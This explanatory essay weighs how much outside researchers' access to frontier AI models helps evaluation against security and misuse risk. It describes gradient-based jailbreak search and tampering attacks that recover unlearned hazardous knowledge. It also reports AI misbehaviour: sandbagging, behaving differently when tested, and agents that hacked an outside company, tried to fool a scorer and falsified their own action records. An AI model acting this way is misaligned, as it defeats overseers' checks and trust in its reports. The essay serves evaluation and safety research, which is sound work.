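# How much access should outside researchers get to frontier AI models? Research value against security and misuse risk

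## What counts as deep access to an AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Familiar examples come from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The companies that build these models keep them on servers they control. Anyone can type a question into a chat page, and programmers can send questions in bulk from their own software through an API (application programming interface). Neither method lets users see what happens inside the model between the question and the answer.

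Many people outside AI companies want more access to the companies' models. Some study how models work, and others test them for dangers at the request of a government or the developer. They ask to inspect a model's internals, retrain it, test a version that does not refuse harmful requests, or hold a copy. People disagree about how much of this access a developer should grant, and the terms they use are hard to follow without some idea of what a model does with a prompt.

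### One prompt, from start to finish

Suppose a researcher sends the words "The capital of France is" through an API. On the developer's servers, an input filter first checks the request for signs of harmful use. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through a long stack of layers, and each layer combines them with its weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The intermediate values each layer produces are called activations, and unlike the weights, they are computed anew for each prompt.

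At the top of the stack the model produces logits, one score for every token that could come next. Say that only three tokens score well: "Paris" with 5, "Lyon" with 3 and "the" with 1. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here z is a token's logit and T is the "temperature", a setting for how random the output is. At T = 1 the three tokens get about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. At T = 2 "Paris" falls to about 67%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process to pick the next. The user sees only "Paris", but a researcher with access to the logits also sees how likely "Lyon" was. Someone without that access could learn this only by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

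An output filter checks the answer before it leaves the server. The two filters and the monitoring of accounts for suspicious use are safeguards outside the model, whereas refusal training builds a safeguard into the model's weights. A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Many recent models also write out their working before the answer, called a chain of thought, which users may see only in summary.

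Gradients are used to train a model, not to produce its answers. Developers measure the model's error with a loss function, then compute how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Those numbers make up the gradient, and training shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so the model above has a loss of 0.14 on "Paris". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data. Someone who wanted this model to answer "Lyon" would start from a loss of 2.14 and keep adjusting the weights until it fell. The same method can teach a model medical terminology or make it refuse less often.

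### From public prompting to a copy of the weights

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access arrangements by depth. The table follows that scheme and adds a last row for possession of the file.

| What the outsider gets | What it allows | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Prompts and answers, with every safeguard on | Black-box |
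| Special querying | The same before release, with filters off, on a helpful-only version, or with the raw chain of thought visible | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | Reading logits, changing how the system picks tokens | Grey-box |
| Some activations | A partial view of the computation | Grey-box |
| Limited fine-tuning | Training the model on the outsider's own data | Grey-box |
| Full internals, on the developer's servers | Reading and altering activations, reading gradients, training with any loss function | White-box |
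| A copy of the weights | All of the above, on the outsider's own hardware | White-box |

Deeper access in this table is not always more dangerous. Access to a helpful-only model counts as black-box because the evaluator still sees only outputs, but Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could ask the model for help with a cyberattack. A researcher who reads activations from a model with its refusals intact has deeper access, which may be much less useful to a criminal.

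Researchers also disagree about what the labels cover. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data in the grey-box tier. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list fine-tuning among the techniques that need something close to white-box access. They also keep a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for documents, training data and internal test results. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study from the London defence think tank RUSI, include training data and development documents in white-box access. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's announcement that it gave an evaluator "grey-box access" unless it lists what the evaluator could do. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from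 an event in May 2026, reported that the field still had no shared working definition of access.

### Reading, changing and possessing

"Deep access" runs together three things that a developer can grant separately.

Reading a model means seeing the values inside it, which include activations, gradients and weights. Changing a model means altering those values, either for a single run or permanently through fine-tuning. A researcher can do either without the other. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of ablation, in which a researcher sets part of the network to zero and learns from what stops working, without ever seeing the original values. Similarly, a customer can fine-tune a model through an API by uploading examples. The developer's servers adjust the weights, and the customer queries the result without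 seeing the weights. Hurel and colleagues list read access and write access separately, and put the ability to modify safety controls under write access.

Possessing a model means having a copy of its weights file. The holder can read and change everything in the file, and this access is permanent. A developer can close an account, log its queries or limit their number, but has no such control over a file on someone else's disk. The holder can also run the model without the filters that the developer places around it.

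Researchers who have a model's weights also need the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from Meta. In a reduced-precision form, it needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000 at the time, not including servers. At the original precision and with the longest prompts, it needs twelve. A university group with the weights but no chips has less usable access than a group with a good API.

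The most important distinction in this dispute is between running computations on a model's weights and downloading them. Casper and colleagues coined the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement that lets a researcher run any computation on a model but not copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement allows gradient-guided attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning and everything else that having the weights allows, except copying them. If that is true in practice, a developer could offer nearly all the research value of the weights without giving them away.

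One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that work on internals needed "full code access to the model in some complicated way", and that nobody could yet provide this through an API. Bucknall and Trager also warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights, so withholding the weights may not fully prevent researchers from obtaining them.

### Who is asking

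*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) defines an external researcher as anyone outside the developer who works on a not-for-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission. This definition covers people with quite different needs.

Academics want to explain why models behave as they do and publish the results. They need model versions that stay available long enough for others to repeat their experiments, and some need to fine-tune models or look inside them. Independent researchers, including people who hunt for flaws without a contract, often can use only the public product. Their tests can look like misuse, and Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers enforcing their terms of service could suspend these researchers, who had few proper ways to appeal.

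Commissioned evaluators usually have the narrower aim of finding out the worst a model could do and whether its safeguards hold. METR measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular tests hacking ability. A helpful-only version and a raw chain of thought may be more useful for this work than seeing the activations. The length of access also matters. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a newer arrangement, evaluators work inside the company, with access to staff and internal systems much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) credits METR with the first assessment of this kind, in March 2026.

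Government institutes do similar testing to serve the state's interests. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has focused on national security since 2025. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds cybersecurity staff who want a powerful model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. They are easily confused with researchers, but they want to use the model's abilities and mostly don't need access to its internals.

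### How the question arose

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of disinformation. Toby Shevlane named the general approach in *Structured access* (2022). Instead of publishing a system for anyone to download, the developer lets people interact with it while keeping control of it. The developer has to restrict harmful uses and stop users from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. The second task conflicts with much research, because researchers often need to modify a model and work out how it functions.

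Bucknall and Trager asked researchers what access they needed. They divided access into five kinds: sampling (sending prompts and seeing outputs, perhaps with logits), fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and a "meta" category for information and materials such as training data, snapshots from training, and families of related models. They then checked which kinds 66 AI safety papers had used.

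Access differed sharply between industry and academic researchers. In 26 of the 37 industry papers, the researchers had internal access to the model they studied. The same was true of one of the 18 academic papers, while ten used open models and five used an API. Only six papers in the sample relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations. None of the 44 papers on alignment (making models behave as intended) or interpretability (explaining their inner workings) relied on an API alone. The sample leans towards industry because Bucknall and Trager built it from the publications of five AI organisations and the papers citing them. The count also covers only finished papers, so it misses any projects that researchers abandoned.

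Seven academics among the twelve interviewees described access as a main factor in whether a project happened at all. Seven interviewees also mentioned studying abilities that appeared only in the largest models, which outsiders could query but not inspect internally. Eight complained that they lacked basic facts about the models they were testing. The report cites a case in which an author explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback, and learned after publication that this was false. Evaluators were more satisfied, and several thought researchers could still learn a good deal from plain prompting.

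Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" with logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, model families and better documentation, with the more sensitive parts reserved for trusted researchers. They left out reading and modifying internals because they judged this access too sensitive and the methods that use it too immature. Part of their survey is now out of date. In 2023, open models were often too weak to substitute for closed ones, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. In 2024, Casper and colleagues went further than the survey, arguing that prompting alone cannot support a rigorous audit. By 2026, Charnock and colleagues were proposing standard access levels for evaluators, to help define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

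### What each side fears

Few people in this debate oppose outside scrutiny itself, but developers worry that it could leak their models or know-how. Hurel and colleagues list theft of the model, reverse engineering, tampering, and state-sponsored attackers who might exploit an evaluator's access. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They consider leaks by third parties unlikely, though a developer may reasonably answer that the theft of model weights can't be undone.

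Researchers and evaluators fear missing a dangerous ability because they lacked the means to find it, and then endorsing a safety claim they could not check. They also distrust how developers choose which research gets access. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers, as gatekeepers, can favour research that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat to them.

Much of this dispute depends on whether de facto white-box access can work as well on a real frontier model as it does in theory. If it can, the strongest security objection applies far more to downloading the weights than to studying the model in depth. If someone could reconstruct the weights from activations, or if serious work on internals cannot be done through a controlled interface, then the access researchers need does conflict with the security developers want.

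## What can deep access reveal that prompting cannot?

Prompting shows an evaluator how a model answers only the prompts that somebody thought to try. A dangerous answer proves that the model can produce one, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't. The test may have left out the prompt that matters, the dangerous answer may be too rare to have come up, or the model may have behaved well because the prompt looked like a test. Casper and colleagues based much of their case for white-box audits on these limitations. Token probabilities, gradients, fine-tuning and readings of activations each address a different part of the problem, some much better than others.

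### How often will a rare answer occur?

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries. The chance that n samples include at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is 0.0001. A thousand samples give the evaluator less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and 10,000 give about 63%. For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 samples of one prompt. A public service that received that prompt a million times a day would give the dangerous answer about 100 times a day.

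A model that refuses a harmful request in its most likely answer can still comply in other samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it complied harmfully at least once for 74% of them.

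Access to token probabilities lets an evaluator calculate how likely a model is to give a particular answer without sampling it repeatedly. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, if the tokens of a five-token answer have probabilities of 2%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 5%, the answer has a probability of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The evaluator submits the prompt with the answer attached and reads all five numbers after a single pass through the model. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of passes.

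However, the evaluator must know which output to score. The same dangerous instructions can be worded in countless ways, each with a tiny probability, and the risk is the sum of those probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, acknowledge that the score of one specified output may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. They also tried scoring a single telling keyword, but that assumes the user can write the first part of the model's answer. Scoring also doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

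Angell and colleagues loosen this requirement by using a classifier to judge whether an answer is harmful, so nobody has to write the answer in advance. They make harmful answers more common by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, a technique called steering. Then they sample from the steered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Suppose the steered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of those answers is 1,000 times more likely than under the original model. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, each counts as a thousandth, and the estimate is 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. On their tests, this matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires token probabilities and the ability to change activations, so ordinary API access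 is not enough.

These measurements cover one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a reassuring figure for one wording is little evidence that another is safe. Jones and colleagues addressed this by measuring many prompts and extrapolating from the riskiest few. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a tenfold error is large when the harm is severe.

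Sampling can't measure the probability of much rarer outputs. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, a feasible number of samples will almost always contain no cases, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Researchers can instead try to estimate these probabilities from the statistics of a model's activations. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that extreme activation values distort these estimates, mostly by making rare events seem more likely than they are.

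### Searching for the prompt nobody would type

Sampling more answers does not help if no one thinks of the dangerous prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to test them all.

Gradients guide the search for a prompt that produces a chosen output. The evaluator picks a target, such as an answer that begins by agreeing to a harmful request, and measures the model's loss on it. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and the evaluator calculates how the loss would change if the numbers representing each token of the prompt changed slightly. This produces a shortlist of promising token swaps. Software tests them, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The finished prompt often looks like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues argue that human testers would be very unlikely to find it.

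For language models, though, I would not put this method at the centre of the case, and neither does the evidence.

Gradient search has a smaller advantage on language models than in image recognition, because text is made of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted slightly, as pixels can. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with gradient-based ones. An evaluator can also run the gradient search on an open-weight model and try the resulting prompt on a closed one, which has worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

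Evaluators with full access can alter a model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt. Activations are continuous, so gradients work well for finding changes that make the model fail. But a failure found this way may not correspond to any prompt a user could send.

### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden abilities

The strongest experimental evidence that deep access can reveal what prompting cannot comes from fine-tuning. Developers often try to suppress a dangerous ability after a model has learned it, and researchers cannot easily tell from prompting whether the developers removed the ability or only stopped the model from showing it.

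Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* using "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge. This gave them 65 models, counting versions saved at different stages of training. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five searched for prompts, some using gradients, and six tampered with the models' activations or weights.

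The original model answered 70% of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. The table gives the scores for four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
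| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked almost perfectly. Tamper attack resistance did hold up against fine-tuning, but it damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

The models were fine-tuned on biology papers, but learning answers from those papers probably explains little of the effect. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. A model could not learn that much biology from one small batch of papers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

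Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering tests are informative about models that the public can only prompt. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed private prompt attacks that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what future prompts might bring out, though it can overstate the danger of a closed model that users cannot fine-tune. Every model in the study also derived from one fairly small Llama model, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered attacks and defences of this kind into a common toolkit, which should make results easier to compare.

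A second line of research starts from models with a known hidden ability. A "password-locked" model performs badly unless the prompt contains a password, so researchers can use the password to check what it can really do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. When researchers had no demonstrations but could grade the answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used locked models to compare elicitation techniques. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a harder kind of lock, which changes the model's internal representations as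 well as its answers.

### Reading activations

A probe is a simple classifier that runs on a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from labelled cases, such as honest and dishonest statements, and finds the weighted sum of activation values that best separates the two groups. The same sum then scores how closely new activations resemble the dishonest group. Prompting can miss this information because a model can represent something internally that never affects its output, or affects it only in situations the evaluator hasn't tried.

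Probes could in principle provide evidence that a problem is absent, which prompting rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. Examples of even-handed answers prove little. If no probe could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model does not adapt. But a simple probe can fail because the model stores the information in a form the probe cannot read, so a negative result should be interpreted cautiously.

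### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which may change how it behaves. This is a bigger problem for prompting than for any other method, because the results may then show how the model behaves in tests rather than in real use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May with the audit-research organisation AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness is always present. Its best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3 and measured how often it took covert actions. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment showed that the reasoning affected behaviour, which ordinary prompting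 could not have shown.

This experiment supports giving researchers access to the chain of thought, with permission to edit it. The case for access to activations depends on evaluation awareness that a model does not write down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, in which tools that read activations detected signs of unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence more generally, which strengthens the case for access to activations.

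The 6.5% figure is hard to check because there is no independent record of what an activation meant. Steering gives a better test because evaluators can observe its effect on the model's behaviour instead of relying on a probe. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

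Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards, plus any steering controls that the developer uses in its own tests. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from these rules, but its request for equal access is hard to dismiss, because if a developer needs steering to trust its own results, an outsider without it is running a weaker test. Apollo's claim that training cannot easily suppress signals in activations is weaker, because earlier research has shown that developers can train a model in ways that hide behaviour from white-box detectors.

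### False alarms in a blind test

In most of these experiments the researchers knew what they were looking for. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and trained odd habits into some of them to cause false alarms. A "blue team" had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models using prompts, transcripts and probes, then another 80 with fine-tuning.

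Before fine-tuning, the blue team was right about one model in five. It suspected all three harmless models, including a padded copy of the small model it was using as a trusted reference. It declared only Cedar fit to deploy, but Cedar was a sandbagger. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes, and Cedar's transcripts showed no sign of sandbagging.

The probes gave Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, raised deception scores on many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had trained one harmless model and Oak, the other sandbagger, to use. The blue team could see this problem but had no clean way to correct for it, and it didn't trust the probes enough to act on the accurate signal about Cedar.

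Fine-tuning on one correct worked example raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the blue team caught Cedar. That brought the number of models caught to only two out of five. The team ran out of time to train on the hacking task where Oak sandbagged, and it wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. Later analysis found that one example would have raised Oak's score on that task by 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised it by only 13, so the jump from fine-tuning would have overstated how much Oak was hiding. Fine-tuning also raised a harmless model's score on hard science questions by 10 points.

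How much these errors matter depends on the evaluator's purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do needs the higher score and can ignore what caused it, but a jump in score after fine-tuning is not enough evidence to accuse a model of sandbagging, or its developer of training it to sandbag. The red team also installed the sandbagging directly, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises in other ways.

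### When better prompting wins

The strongest challenge to the case for white-box access comes from tests in which black-box tools did better. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. One model gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing it, and another followed a coded instruction. The most effective technique was to write the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This technique and a close variant revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for both models.

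Tools that read activations improved on plain questioning but did less well. A model that refuses at once may never use its secret, which leaves nothing in the activations to find. An earlier draft of the study rated these tools more highly on a third model, which was hiding a single word. That model's training data was so narrow that it left an unrealistically strong trace in the activations, and the researchers corrected this by mixing in ordinary conversations.

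*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation, in 56 models. An AI agent questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text outside the chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confessing. Steering models towards "honesty" was the biggest failure, cutting success to 22.3% overall, because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and so misled the agent.

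The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and often used its tools badly, so a skilled human might get more out of activations. However, planting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable traces, which should have helped the white-box tools. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Some of the "black-box" methods in these studies, however, need more flexible querying than an ordinary chat page offers, such as writing the start of the model's answer or dropping the chat format. Developers could allow this without exposing any activations, and present evidence suggests it would often help an auditor more than access to activations would.

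Prompting is not always enough to reveal a hidden loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that favoured a particular politician, but only when a user already held extreme views of the right kind. The models did this in about 70% of such conversations. Five black-box techniques, including writing the start of the model's reply, never detected the loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician it served, and even then no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box tools, so their result shows a weakness in prompting but not that access to activations would fix it. An AI monitor did pick out the poisoned examples when it read samples of the training data, but an auditor who had a complete copy of the weights and no training data could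 not run that check.

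## What does outside verification add to a developer's own testing?

Outside verification is useful mainly because it is independent. An outsider has less to lose from bad news and brings tests the developer did not design, and the public and governments have more reason to believe the result. Without these advantages, an outsider with the same access as the developer would mostly repeat its work. The developer can already read its model's activations, fine-tune it and search its training data, and it employs the people who built the model.

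Some outside verification is useful even with little access. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models through APIs, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following higher-priority instructions when a user contradicted them, and that they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts. Each company had far less access than the other's own staff, but added something because it used different tests. The models were already public, so the findings came too late to affect their release. The companies also had some reason to soften their criticism, because they were rivals about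 to publish findings on each other.

### Finding what the developer missed

Preparing evidence for outside reviewers can expose gaps in a developer's own checks before the reviewers see anything. In one of the best-documented cases, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had had full access to this set all along. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

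Outsiders' tests can also produce behaviour that the developer then has to explain. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published this in August 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the case also counts partly against outside testing, because the institute exposed bystanders to harm by deliberately leaving the internet connection on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

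Outside researchers can study some questions that no single developer can. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, read the raw chains of thought, and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether these internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

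Rivals are unlikely to show each other such material, so an industry-wide judgement more or less requires an outsider. METR's summary, however, names no decision that a company made because of the report. METR did warn that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust in the coming months, and less than four months after the assessment period ended, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

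### Six days at OpenAI

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It reported an attack by an autonomous AI system on July 11, 2026, and ten days later OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how the models behaved.

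The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning, plus the contents of an improvised message board that the agents had used to coordinate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions.

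The investigators also corrected an early account of the agents' goal. The transcripts suggested that stealing test solutions was secondary, although The Decoder, covering Hugging Face's forensic analysis, had reported it as the goal. Of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for a general way to fool the scorer. A developer that only secured the answers would therefore leave the more common goal unaddressed. The figures are rough, because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully.

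OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. This leaves open whether OpenAI would have reached the same view alone.

### Access is not evidence

By September 2026, leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that the results are useful. The investigation at OpenAI illustrates the problem in that title.

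OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This kind of search shows how attackers behaved but can easily miss agents that used the board for other purposes. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

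If the outside researchers had stopped after two days, they would have had impressive access but no good way to tell how much they were missing. A pre-release test of less than a week, like the ones on Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaves little time to discover that the first batch of data was the wrong one.

More days would not have solved every problem with the investigation. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the reading agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and could not rule out that the reading agents had lied.

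The agreed scope also excluded some of the questions that matter most for OpenAI's next decision: whether its safeguards were effective, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned fixes would work.

### What is a reviewer's agreement worth?

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions about risk in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and did so twice more in the autumn of 2026.

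The October 2026 review is the more troubling of those two. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

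The internal report included examples Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic already had the examples, so on this point the review gave it a second opinion but no new facts. Everyone else got a warning they could not have drawn from the public report, but they can't judge whether it is fair without seeing the examples.

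The review also came too late to prompt the most visible change in Anthropic's position. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

METR had much fuller access, including extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That disagreement is specific enough for a company to act on. But the two reviews covered different risks, so they don't show that the extra access produced the more specific finding.

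How far a reviewer's agreement should reassure anyone depends on what the reviewer would have said about a dangerous model. Say there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the reviewer passes 95% of safe models but also 60% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the chance of danger is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.066

or about 6.6%, which is not much better than before. If the reviewer passed only 10% of dangerous models, a pass would bring the chance down to about 1.2%. Deep access can help by making the reviewer more likely to notice the danger. But a reviewer who notices it and keeps quiet has still passed the model, and more access does nothing about that.

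### How independent are the outsiders?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists have different incentives from company staff. A catastrophe would harm the outside scientists too, but they gain much less from faster development. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, a pressure outside evaluators do not face.

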